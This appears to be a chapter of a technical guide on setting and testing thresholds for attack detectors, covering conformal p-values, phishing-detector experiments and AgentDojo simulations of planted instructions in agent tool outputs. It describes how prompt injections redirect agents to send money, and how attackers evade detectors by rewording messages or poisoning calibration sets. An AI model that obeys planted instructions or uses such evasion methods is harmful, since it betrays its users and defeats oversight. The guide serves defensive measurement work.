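Small samples also push the average rate above the budget. Suppose a new legitimate prompt of the same kind as the 200 Dolly prompts is equally likely to hold any rank among the 201 scores. It exceeds the old third-highest score if it ranks in the top three, which has a probability of 3/201, or 1.5%, although the budget was 1%. With 2,000 examples, the probability is 21/2,001, or 1.05%, so the bias nearly disappears.

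### Counting the new input as one of the examples

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that add statistical guarantees to any scoring system, removes this bias by including the new input in the count. For an input x with anomaly score s(x) and a calibration set of n legitimate examples, the conformal p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

The system flags x when p(x) is at most α, the false-positive budget.

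The guarantee follows from the ranking argument above. If no scores tie, p(x) is the new input's rank, counted from the top, divided by n + 1. A legitimate input is equally likely to hold each of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability that its rank is at most α(n + 1) can't exceed α. Ties can only make flagging rarer, because the formula treats a tied calibration score as ranking above the new input's score, which raises p(x). The guarantee holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

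A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of legitimate inputs would look at least as unusual as the one being tested. It isn't the probability that the input is harmless, which also depends on how common harmful inputs are.

With 2,000 legitimate examples and a 1% budget, the rule flags an input if (1 + k)/2,001 is at most 0.01, where k is the number of examples that score at least as high as the input. This means k can be at most 19, so the threshold is the 20th-highest calibration score, one place stricter than under the simple method. The table gives the largest k for other cases.

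| Legitimate examples | 5% budget | 1% budget | 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0 | never flags |
| 1,000 | 49 | 9 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 99 | 19 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 499 | 99 | 9 |

A false-positive budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 legitimate examples, because the smallest possible p-value with n examples is 1/(n + 1). With 998 examples, that minimum is 1/999, just above 0.001, so the system would never flag anything. With 999, it flags only inputs that score higher than every example.

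When scores don't tie, the rule uses almost the whole budget. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a lower limit on the false-positive rate, which is 20/2,001, or 0.9995%, for 2,000 examples and a 1% budget. Small calibration sets can leave more of the budget unused because ranks are whole numbers. By the formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), the rule uses the whole budget when α(n + 1) is a whole number, where α is the budget and n is the number of calibration examples. With 198 examples and a 1% budget, the average false-positive rate is about 0.5%, and one more example raises it to exactly 1%.

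The shop's chatbot has scores for ten customer messages, and its detector may flag at most one customer in ten. A threshold of 60 meets this limit on those ten messages, but ten examples are too few to justify a threshold that low. The conformal rule flags a message only if it scores above all ten, which raises the threshold to 74, and the detector then catches two of the five attacks instead of three.

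### What exchangeability requires

The argument holds only if a new legitimate input's score is equally likely to take any rank when ranked with the calibration scores. The underlying condition is called exchangeability: if the calibration examples and the new legitimate input were shuffled together, no one could tell from the scores which one was new.

Random sampling from one stable stream of legitimate traffic satisfies this condition. The condition fails if the calibration set comes from office emails and the new inputs from a public mailing list, or if the operator changes the detector after scoring the calibration examples. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the two kinds of legitimate traffic differ by a total variation distance of ε, the false-positive rate is at most α + ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities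 that two distributions assign to the same event. With α set to 1%, a distance of 2% could raise the false-positive rate to 3%.

The way an operator collects legitimate examples can also break exchangeability. Bista and colleagues note that emails confirmed as legitimate are often ones that a system cleared automatically or an analyst checked. Messages that an earlier detector cleared probably have low scores on a similar new one. A threshold computed only from them would be too low, so customers with unusual messages would see more false positives than the budget allows.

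Attacks hidden among the calibration examples raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why such contamination usually makes conformal p-values too cautious. If 20 of 2,000 supposedly legitimate messages are attacks that score above everything else, the 20th-highest score belongs to an attack, and the 1% rule flags only inputs that score higher than at least one of those attacks. False positives fall, but so does the detection rate. An attacker who can get high-scoring messages labelled as legitimate can weaken the control this way.

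Even under exchangeability, the guarantee applies only to legitimate users as a whole. If 5% of the shop's customers write in two languages and they account for all the false positives, the shop flags one in five of them at an overall rate of 1%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes how to address this by calibrating a separate threshold for each group. The operator must be able to recognise the group when a message arrives, and each group needs at least 99 examples for a 1% false-positive rate.

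### How far one calibration set can be off

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An operator uses only one set, and the resulting threshold's true false-positive rate may be above or below the budget. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes this spread with an existing result: if no scores tie, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. For a 1% budget, that gives these ranges.

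| Legitimate examples | Range containing the true false-positive rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 legitimate examples, the true false-positive rate for a 1% target can exceed 1.5%. The chance of this, calculated from the distribution of the true rate, is about 3%.

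A smaller error budget α requires more calibration examples n, because the relative spread of the true error rate depends on nα, roughly the number of calibration examples above the threshold. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes, but its illustration uses a 10% error budget, with the true rate typically between 8% and 12%. Matching that relative accuracy at a 1% budget takes about 11,000 examples.

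An operator who has promised customers a limit may want more than a good average. Tong and colleagues choose the threshold so that the true rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n legitimate scores, the probability of exceeding the budget is at most

Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)ʲ · αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j from k to n

and the method takes the smallest k for which this sum is no larger than δ. With 2,000 examples, a 1% budget and δ at 5%, the threshold moves from the 20th-highest score to the 13th-highest. The average false-positive rate drops to 0.65%, and the unused third of the budget pays for the extra certainty.

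This version also needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) examples, which is 59 when α and δ are both 5%. If δ stays at 5%, the minimum rises to 299 for an α of 1% and 2,995 for an α of 0.1%. Bates and colleagues offer an even stricter correction that holds for every budget at once, which suits an operator who uses several thresholds or may change the budget later.

They also show how conformal p-values can limit the share of alerts that are false. The operator collects a batch of m inputs, sorts their p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i · q/m. Flagging the first i inputs keeps the expected share of false alerts at or below q, again on average over calibration sets. This is useful when staff time is the main limit, but it requires a lot of data when attacks are rare. Suppose a batch of one million requests contains 90 attacks that outscore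 all legitimate examples, and the operator wants at most half of its alerts to be false. The operator would need about 11,000 legitimate examples before it could expect to flag anything.

### Testing the rule on email

In October 2026, Bista and colleagues reported how the conformal rule compares with common alternatives. They assembled 39,935 emails from public collections of phishing, spam and ordinary mail, and scored them with three detectors. They trained BERT, a small language model, on 26,202 of the emails. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two older general-purpose models, for the probability that an email was phishing, without training them on the task.

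For each detector, they set thresholds for a 1% budget in four ways:

- a raw threshold, chosen on 3,742 validation emails, of which 1,705 were legitimate;
- temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses all the detector's probabilities by one fitted number before choosing the threshold;
- isotonic regression, which replaces the probabilities using a fitted step function that never decreases;
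- the conformal rule, using a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails.

They then measured the results on another 7,991 emails, including 3,911 legitimate ones.

| Detector | Distinct scores | False positives, raw | Detection, raw | False positives, conformal | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
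| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave results identical to the raw threshold for all three detectors. Isotonic regression did the same for Claude and GPT-4o, but raised BERT's false positives to 1.3%. Only the conformal rule stayed within budget for all three.

Claude's raw threshold exceeded the budget by too much for an unlucky sample to explain. If the validation emails resemble the test emails, a threshold that flags 4% of legitimate emails should flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, but the budget allowed only 17. The likely cause is that many emails scored exactly at the threshold and the raw method flagged them all. The conformal formula counts those ties against flagging. Flagging only scores strictly above the raw threshold would probably have given the same result as the conformal rule.

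Bista and colleagues also calculate that at a phishing rate of 2%, the conformal rule would cut BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. Both thresholds were within the 1% limit, and the conformal one happened to be stricter. A different calibration set could have made it the looser of the two, so the reduction isn't evidence for the guarantee.

They repeated the BERT test with smaller calibration sets. The average false-positive rate was 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 examples to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 examples. The standard deviation of zero they report at 2,000 is misleading because they had only one set of that size to draw. The rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points across independent sets of 2,000, according to the Beta distribution.

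*ConformalGuard* is a preprint, and it tests detection of unwanted email more than detection of phishing, because 71.3% of the emails it counts as attacks are ordinary spam. Its email collections also differ so much that a simple classifier could identify an email's collection from the text 97.7% of the time. Part of a detector's detection rate may therefore come from recognising the collection. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the detection rates because all four methods used the same scores.

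### When a detector has only ten scores

Claude returned only 11 different probabilities, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, and GPT-4o returned ten. A threshold can fall between two neighbouring values, but it can't separate emails with the same value. Temperature scaling changes the values but not their order, so the same emails stay on the same side of the threshold. Isotonic regression can't separate emails with the same value either. The next table gives the detection rate for each conformal budget, with the measured false-positive rate in brackets.

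| Budget | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.0%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 0.5% | 99.2% (0.3%) | 72.9% (0.2%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 1% | 99.5% (0.6%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 5% | 99.9% (5.2%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 88.7% (1.5%) |
| 10% | 100% (9.7%) | 97.0% (6.0%) | 95.3% (6.7%) |

GPT-4o has no operating point between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1.5%. A strict 1% budget therefore leaves 44% of attacks undetected, while allowing 1.5% would catch another 32% of attacks. Under the cost rule, the looser setting is better when K, the loss from undefended attacks, exceeds about 0.04 (1.4/32.3). An operator who sees a gap like this should reconsider whether the budget has to be exactly 1%.

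Bista and colleagues also tried to get finer scores from GPT-4o by letting its answers vary at random and averaging several runs. A single random run gave 33 distinct scores but detected only 28.5% of attacks within the 1% false-positive limit, fewer than the original ten-score version. Averaging three runs gave 105 distinct scores and detected 73.2% of attacks, with false positives at 0.5%. More distinct scores alone didn't improve detection, so averaging probably helped because it also cancelled some of the randomness. However, averaging three runs triples the number of model calls, and it still detected far fewer attacks than BERT.

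Breaking ties at random needs no extra calls, because the system flags just enough of the tied emails to use up the budget. This raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80.0%, with false positives at 1.1%, but 17.2% of all decisions depended on a random number. Two customers with equal scores could get different treatment. On a chatbot, an attacker might resend a blocked message until the random draw let it through.

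Finer scores can also come from the probability that a model assigns to each possible token of its answer. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) tested this on two models and found that 65% to 94% of the scores were above 0.99, where rounding to four decimals merged many of them. Temperature scaling helped by spreading the scores out before rounding, but it brought no benefit for systems that stored exact values. Seven of the nine models in the study did not expose token probabilities, so this option is often unavailable.

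Bista and colleagues' system uses each email's p-value to choose a response. It clears emails with p-values above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and blocks the rest. The guarantee limits how many legitimate emails receive each response or a stricter one. These limits need checking against staff capacity. In their example of a company with 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, the 0.10 cut-off would allow almost 5,000 legitimate emails a day to be sent for review or blocked.

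### Thresholds chosen with labelled attacks

Many researchers choose thresholds using labelled examples of both attacks and legitimate inputs. Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, do this for a jailbreak detector that reads a language model's internal activity. They pick the threshold with the highest F-score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks:

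F = (1 + β²) · precision · detection rate / (β² · precision + detection rate)

A β below 1 gives precision more weight than the detection rate, and a β above 1 does the opposite. Goren and colleagues set β to 0.2 to avoid excessive refusals, which gave a threshold of 0.88 for the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The choice of β largely determines the threshold. For the shop's 15 messages, a β of 0.2 selects a threshold of 80, a β of 1 selects 60, and a β of 2 selects 10. β therefore serves much the same purpose as K in the cost rule, but it is harder to interpret, because a manager can discuss how many blocked customers are as bad as one leaked address, while few people have an intuition for a β of 0.2.

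Precision also depends on the share of attacks in the labelled data. At a threshold of 60, three of the shop's four flagged messages are attacks, so precision is 75%. If the shop had one attack for every 100 customer messages, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 6%. With β = 1, the best threshold would then be 80 instead of 60. Maximizing the F-score on a data set with many attacks therefore usually gives a threshold that is too low for real traffic, unless the operator reweights the examples to match the expected base rate.

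Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) balance the two error rates directly in *Beyond the Prompt*. Their detector protects diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. One classifier scores the model's internal activity for the prompt, another scores it for the still-empty answer, and the detector takes a weighted average of the two scores. Hazimeh and colleagues tried many combinations of weight and threshold on labelled data. From those where neither error rate could be lowered without raising the other, they picked a balanced one.

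On the model LLaDA-8B, this lowered the average attack success rate from 63.3% to 3.3%. Refusals rose from 12.2% to 15.6% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Unlike F-scores, error rates don't depend on the share of inputs that are attacks, but balancing them still requires an assumption about how bad each kind of error is. Giving them equal weight amounts to setting K to 1. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, that treats a missed attack as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

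Some choices require labelled attacks as well as legitimate data. Hazimeh's method chose how much weight to give each classifier, and a calibration set without attacks contains no information about that. *SALLIE* (2026), which detects jailbreaks and prompt injections from a model's internal activity, uses both. It keeps only configurations with a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% on validation data, then picks the one that misses the fewest attacks. For text, 53 configurations met the limit on both models used for development. An operator who tries many configurations will find some that meet the limit by luck, and should therefore compute the final threshold on fresh legitimate examples.

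Setting the threshold by F-score or by balancing error rates suits an operator who has labelled attacks similar to those it expects, knows roughly how common attacks are and hasn't promised a limit on false positives. It also suits researchers comparing detectors on a shared test. The conformal rule is better when legitimate examples are plentiful, attack examples are scarce or outdated, and each false positive blocks a person.

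### A guarantee for customers, none for attacks

Like any false-positive budget, the conformal guarantee does not cover the detection rate. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it. With a 1% budget, that detector would flag 1% of legitimate inputs and 1% of attacks. Claude's detection rate at a 0.1% budget is only 4.0%, but it has the same guarantee as BERT's 96.8%.

A detector whose probabilities are accurate on average can still be badly wrong about attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a detector gives and how often it is right. In one test of Prompt-Guard-2, a detector of prompt injections, the error was 0.062 over all inputs, low enough to pass a normal audit. On the attacks alone it was 0.907, which means the detector gave them an average probability of only about 9% of being attacks.

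The same mathematics can limit missed attacks if the operator calibrates on attacks. *A Gentle Introduction* describes calibrating each class separately, and Tong and colleagues present their method as a way to control whichever error matters more, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. The shop could use its five attacks to keep the expected miss rate below 20% by flagging every message that scores at least 11, the lowest attack score, because a sixth attack of the same kind would score below all five with a probability of one in six. To keep false positives within 10%, however, it may flag only messages that score above 74, so no single threshold meets both limits. The shop could block messages above 74 and send those from 11 to 74 to a reviewer, but that range contains six of its ten customers.

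The limit on missed attacks is also much less reliable, because it requires future attacks to be exchangeable with past ones, and adaptive attackers change their messages to evade the detector. The AlignTree results varied widely by type of attack. On a small Qwen model, the detector cut the success rate of PAIR from 51% to 6% and that of AutoDAN, another automated attack, from 48% to zero. Its training data included examples of both but not of PromptInject, whose success rate fell only from 50% to 41%. The detector did stop most unfamiliar requests for malicious code, cutting their success rate from 91% to 4%.

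The false-positive guarantee doesn't depend on what attackers send, as long as they can't tamper with the calibration set or change how legitimate users behave. An adaptive attacker can reduce the detection rate to zero without affecting the guarantee, so an operator has to measure the detection rate separately and check that it is acceptable. Bista and colleagues do this for their own results and would reject GPT-4o's single-run scores for a 1% budget because the detector misses too many attacks.

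## Testing settings in simulation

An operator can use legitimate traffic to set a threshold that keeps false positives within an acceptable limit, but needs attacks to measure how many the threshold stops. Attacks on real customers' accounts could do harm, so a simulation test runs them on a copy of the system and its surroundings. The shop could connect its chatbot to records of invented customers and their addresses, send it the same messages at several thresholds, and count the leaks at each one.

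The test attacks can be harmless too. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested whether an instruction hidden in one email could spread along a chain of three AI email assistants. The instruction only asked each assistant to add seven to a ticket number and pass the request on. Each assistant received a new ticket number, so a correct sum showed that it had followed the instruction rather than copied an earlier answer.

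### The sweep

A sweep is a series of test runs that differ only in the setting. The operator

1. defines legitimate tasks, attacks and automatic checks that decide whether each one succeeded;
2. runs everything with the control off, for comparison;
3. repeats the runs at each setting and records the attack success rate, the share of legitimate tasks completed, the false-positive rate and the added delay;
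4. drops any setting that another one matches or beats on every measure;
5. chooses among the rest with the cost rule or a false-positive budget;
6. confirms the choice on tasks and attacks that played no part in it.

A test should count completed tasks and false positives separately because neither number can be inferred from the other. Input noise can spoil an answer without triggering the detector. Even a low false-positive rate can stop many tasks if each task involves many checks. If a system reads ten documents per task and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm that stops the work, almost 10% of tasks fail.

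*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) gives an example of the fourth step. LlamaFirewall is a set of open-source guards from Meta, and PromptGuard is its jailbreak detector. The paper measures three versions of PromptGuard on English prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92 ms |
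| PromptGuard 2, large | 0.98 | 97.5% | 92 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, small | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19 ms |

The operator can drop PromptGuard 1, because the large version of PromptGuard 2 catches far more attacks with the same delay and false-positive rate. PromptGuard 1 has a slightly higher AUROC, but that doesn't help at this threshold. Both versions of PromptGuard 2 remain candidates, since the large one catches more attacks and the small one is faster. In a task with 18 sequential checks, the large version adds about 1.7 seconds and the small one about 0.3.

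Sweeping a threshold takes less computing than sweeping a noise level. The operator can record the detector's scores once and apply any threshold to them later, but each new noise level σ changes the inputs and requires new runs. Reusing recorded scores gives only approximate results when a system works in several steps, because blocking one step changes what happens next.

The rates at each threshold should come from counting the inputs that reach it. Xiao found that the public code for one detector instead estimated them by interpolating between points on the ROC curve, which affected all 21 published configurations. For one configuration, the code reported a false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but only 23 of the 1,500 legitimate inputs, or 1.5%, reached that threshold.

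### Planted instructions in a simulated office

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email or makes a payment. As it works, it reads text from strangers. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, and a user who only asked for a summary of the inbox may never notice. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test environment for this kind of prompt injection.

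AgentDojo simulates a Slack workspace, a travel agency, a bank, and an office with email, a calendar and files. Its first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The bank's 16 tasks and nine goals make 144 attack cases, and the four environments have 629 in total.

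After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the bill was paid and whether any money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge. They report the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, completed 69.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.1% under attack. The attacker achieved their goal in 47.7% of cases. The researchers then added a small classifier that checked the output of every tool and stopped the agent if it detected an injection. This reduced the attack success rate to about 8%, but task completion under attack fell to 21.1%.

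Part of that loss comes from correct detections. When the detector finds an attack, it stops the agent, which also ends the user's task, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the work succeeds. Removing the suspicious text and continuing might save some of these tasks. The rest of the loss comes from false alarms, which Debenedetti and colleagues considered too frequent.

A simpler control is to restrict the agent's tools. Before the agent reads any outside text, it chooses the tools that the task requires and loses access to the others, so an agent asked to summarise emails can't send one. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, and the agent completed 56.3% of tasks under attack. The detector did worse on both measures, so an operator who compared only detector thresholds would have tuned a control that wasn't worth using. Restricting tools still leaves a gap, because in 17% of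 the cases the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack.

Attack success rates differ widely between environments, which the averages do not show. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, while no attack achieved one of the attacker goals in the travel agency. An operator should therefore give most weight to results from the environment that resembles its own.

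A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is incompetent. One model, Command R+, let through fewer than 1% of attacks but completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes checking for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails at that, its failure to carry out the same goal under attack isn't evidence of security.

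### What each guard costs in finished work

Chennabasappa and colleagues compared detectors on AgentDojo. They set each detector's threshold at the point where false alarms reduced task completion by 3%, then compared attack success rates. This expresses the false-positive budget as lost work, which is easier for a manager to judge than the share of harmless texts flagged.

They also combined PromptGuard 2 with AlignmentCheck, in which a larger language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and flags departures from the user's request. The results below are averages over ten models.

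| Guard | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Chennabasappa and colleagues call the drop from 47.7% to 42.7% modest. Ten models each attempted 97 tasks without attacks, so they completed 463 of 970 tasks without a guard and 414 with both. The guards therefore stopped 49 of 463 successful runs, or more than one in ten. The loss looks smaller in percentage points because the agents failed more than half of the tasks even without guards. For an agent that completes 90% of its tasks, the same rate of false alarms would lower the completion rate by nearly ten percentage points.

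The guards also miss some of the same attacks. PromptGuard 2 let through 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their errors were independent, about 7% would get past both, but the measured share was 10%.

The best choice again depends on K, the loss from undefended attacks per legitimate task, measured here in failed tasks. PromptGuard 2 is worth adding when K exceeds about 0.07, because it prevents ten successful attacks in 100 and causes 0.7 legitimate tasks in 100 to fail. Using both PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck is better when K exceeds about 0.75. AlignmentCheck alone remains after the fourth step of the sweep because no other option beats it on both measures, but it doesn't give the lowest total loss at any K.

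These figures come from replaying recorded runs with one type of attack. A run counted as defended if a guard flagged it at any point, so an alarm after the money had been sent could still count as prevention.

*CT0* (2026), which introduces a transformer model for cybersecurity, reports a smaller but more recent test with live agents. The test used 32 AgentDojo tasks and two fixed attacks.

| Guard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack |
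|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 |
| S1 | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 |
| S2 | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 |

The S2 guard did better than S1 on both measures, so S1 can be dropped. A fixed filter that looks for text patterns blocked all 64 attacks and would have been picked on attack success alone. With that filter, however, the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

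Even a test that measures completed work can overstate how well a detector performs. If only attackers give instructions in the simulated emails and web pages, a detector can score highly by flagging every instruction. Real pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as how to return a parcel. *AgentDyn* (2026) adds helpful instructions like these, along with longer and more open-ended tasks. Nearly all the defences that had looked almost perfect on earlier benchmarks struggled on it. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard immediately before each tool call, measures attack success and task completion on both AgentDyn and AgentDojo.

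### Weather in a driving simulator

Simulation can also test an anomaly threshold for a camera. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduces SelfOracle, a detector meant to warn a self-driving car before it crashes or leaves the road, so a person or backup system can take over.

SelfOracle works best with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each camera image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The network is trained only on normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the original and rebuilt images. The system averages this score over several recent images so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm.

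Stocco and colleagues didn't set the threshold by counting calibration scores, as the conformal rule does. They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve for positive quantities with a long upper tail, to the scores from normal driving. For a chosen false-alarm rate ε, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F(x) is the share of the fitted distribution at or below a score of x. In their example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392. The average score is then 15/392, or 0.038, and the threshold is 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.065 for 1%. A fitted curve can give a very strict threshold without thousands of examples, but only if the real scores follow it far into the tail.

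They tested three driving networks on three tracks in eight conditions, which made 72 simulations of two laps each. One condition matched training, and the others added rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or a combination of these. The simulator recorded each time the car crashed or left the road, then returned it to a safe position. An alarm counted as a correct prediction if it came during a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

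| Image model | Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 60% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| Deep autoencoder | 5% | 56% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
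| Sequence model (LSTM) | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.7% |

The deep autoencoder at 5% can be dropped, because the simple one at 1% predicted more failures with fewer false alarms in both kinds of conditions. The variational autoencoder at 5% predicted the most failures but raised frequent false alarms. False-alarm rates are shares of three-second windows, so 4.6% means about one false alarm a minute in normal driving, and 0.2% means one every 25 minutes. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the results give 4.6%.

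The sequence model predicts each image from the previous ones. It had an AUROC of 0.915, close to the variational autoencoder's 0.924, but predicted only 10% of failures. The fitted threshold was probably much too high for its scores. When a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate produces almost no false alarms in normal driving, the operator should try a lower one.

Unusual conditions raised the false-alarm rate even when the car stayed on the road. The detector correctly flagged heavy rain as unfamiliar, but unfamiliar conditions did not always lead to a failure. An operator who set the threshold using sunny conditions would get more than twice the expected number of alarms in bad weather.

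Stocco and colleagues also tested whether SelfOracle could predict failures earlier. It did almost as well six seconds ahead, when a car at the simulator's top speed of 30 miles an hour is about 80 metres from the accident. They caution that this result may depend on their having made the weather worsen gradually in the tests. A pedestrian stepping into the road would give much less warning. SelfOracle scored recorded images and never took control of the car, so the experiment doesn't show how many accidents its alarms would have prevented.

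The experiment tested unusual conditions, such as rain and darkness, and included no attackers. An attacker can adjust inputs to keep the anomaly score low, so the 77% can't be read as a detection rate for attacks. The differences between a simulated car and a physical one are a separate limitation.

### How many runs are enough

If no attack succeeds in a test, the true attack success rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

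p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Attacks, none successful | 95% upper bound on the attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The pattern filter that blocked all 64 attacks could therefore have a true attack success rate of more than 4%. Even after 300 failed attacks, the rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts.

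Low false-positive rates are just as hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 10,000 legitimate inputs produces 10 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 (√10). About 95% of such tests would give between 4 and 16 alarms, or a measured rate between 0.04% and 0.16%. With only 1,000 inputs, there is a 37% chance of no false alarms.

Comparing two settings takes even more data. In the CT0 test, two successes in 64 attacks are compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, and four successes with up to 15%, so the test can't establish that S2 stops more attacks than S1. The difference in completed tasks, 22 versus 13 of the same 32, is harder to attribute to chance. For another comparison in the same test, *CT0* reports a 14-point difference in attack success with a 95% interval that includes zero.

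All these formulas require independent tests, but benchmarks often reuse the same material. Suppose 300 attacks consist of ten rewordings each of 30 ideas, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The test then has only 30 independent attacks, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Similarly, AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues) reports GPT-4o's completion rate without attacks as 69.0%, plus or minus 3.6 points. That margin corresponds to 629 independent tasks, but the benchmark had only 97 different tasks, which would give a margin of about 9 points. Adding new tasks and attack ideas is therefore more useful than adding variations.

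### Confirming the choice on unseen tests

The setting that does best in a sweep probably owes part of its result to luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true attack success rate of 5%, and the operator tests each against 100 different attacks. The chance that at least one setting lets through at most one attack is about 53%. If the operator picks that setting and reports its measured rate, the reported rate will be 1% or less, though the true rate is 5%. A fresh test of the chosen setting removes this bias.

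The fresh test should also be of a different kind from the first. In Xiao's email experiment, the detector compared each reply with earlier emails and flagged replies that repeated too much of them. Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two language models, Luna and Sol, using 192 legitimate replies from each, and the detector flagged none of those replies. If later replies were independent and of the same kind, this result would suggest a false-positive rate below about 1.6%.

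Xiao then tested the thresholds on replies to new request templates, with source emails in a new format. The detector flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from Luna (8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (36%). Testing on a random sample of replies held back from the original templates would have missed this problem, because those replies would have resembled the calibration set. The stricter threshold also caught only one of the 19 Luna messages that spread the instruction, while the default threshold caught 11.

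The false-positive rate in a simulation also depends on the mix of tasks. At the default threshold, the detector flagged 36% of Luna's legitimate replies. It flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgements but 77% of the replies to requests to quote an earlier email. Half of the tasks in the test required extensive copying. In an office where 95% of replies are acknowledgements and 5% contain quotations, the same detector would flag about 4% of replies. An operator should therefore record results for each type of task and weight them by that type's share of its own traffic.

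### Attackers who respond to the control

A sweep over a fixed list of attacks tests the same attacks at every setting, but attackers can adapt. In the shop's example, a threshold of 60 catches an attack that scores 62. If the attacker rewords the blocked message so that it scores 55 and still works, the attack gets through, and the 60% detection rate from the table no longer applies. Operators tend to choose a threshold just below the scores of the attacks on their list, so a small change to those attacks may be enough to avoid detection.

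A detector can also do well in tests because developers and testers often use the same public collections of attacks. It can learn the typical phrases in those collections without learning what makes an instruction malicious. For GPT-4o, Debenedetti and colleagues found that changing only the wording around the attacker's goal raised the attack success rate from under 4% to more than 45%, so a result based on one wording doesn't carry over to others.

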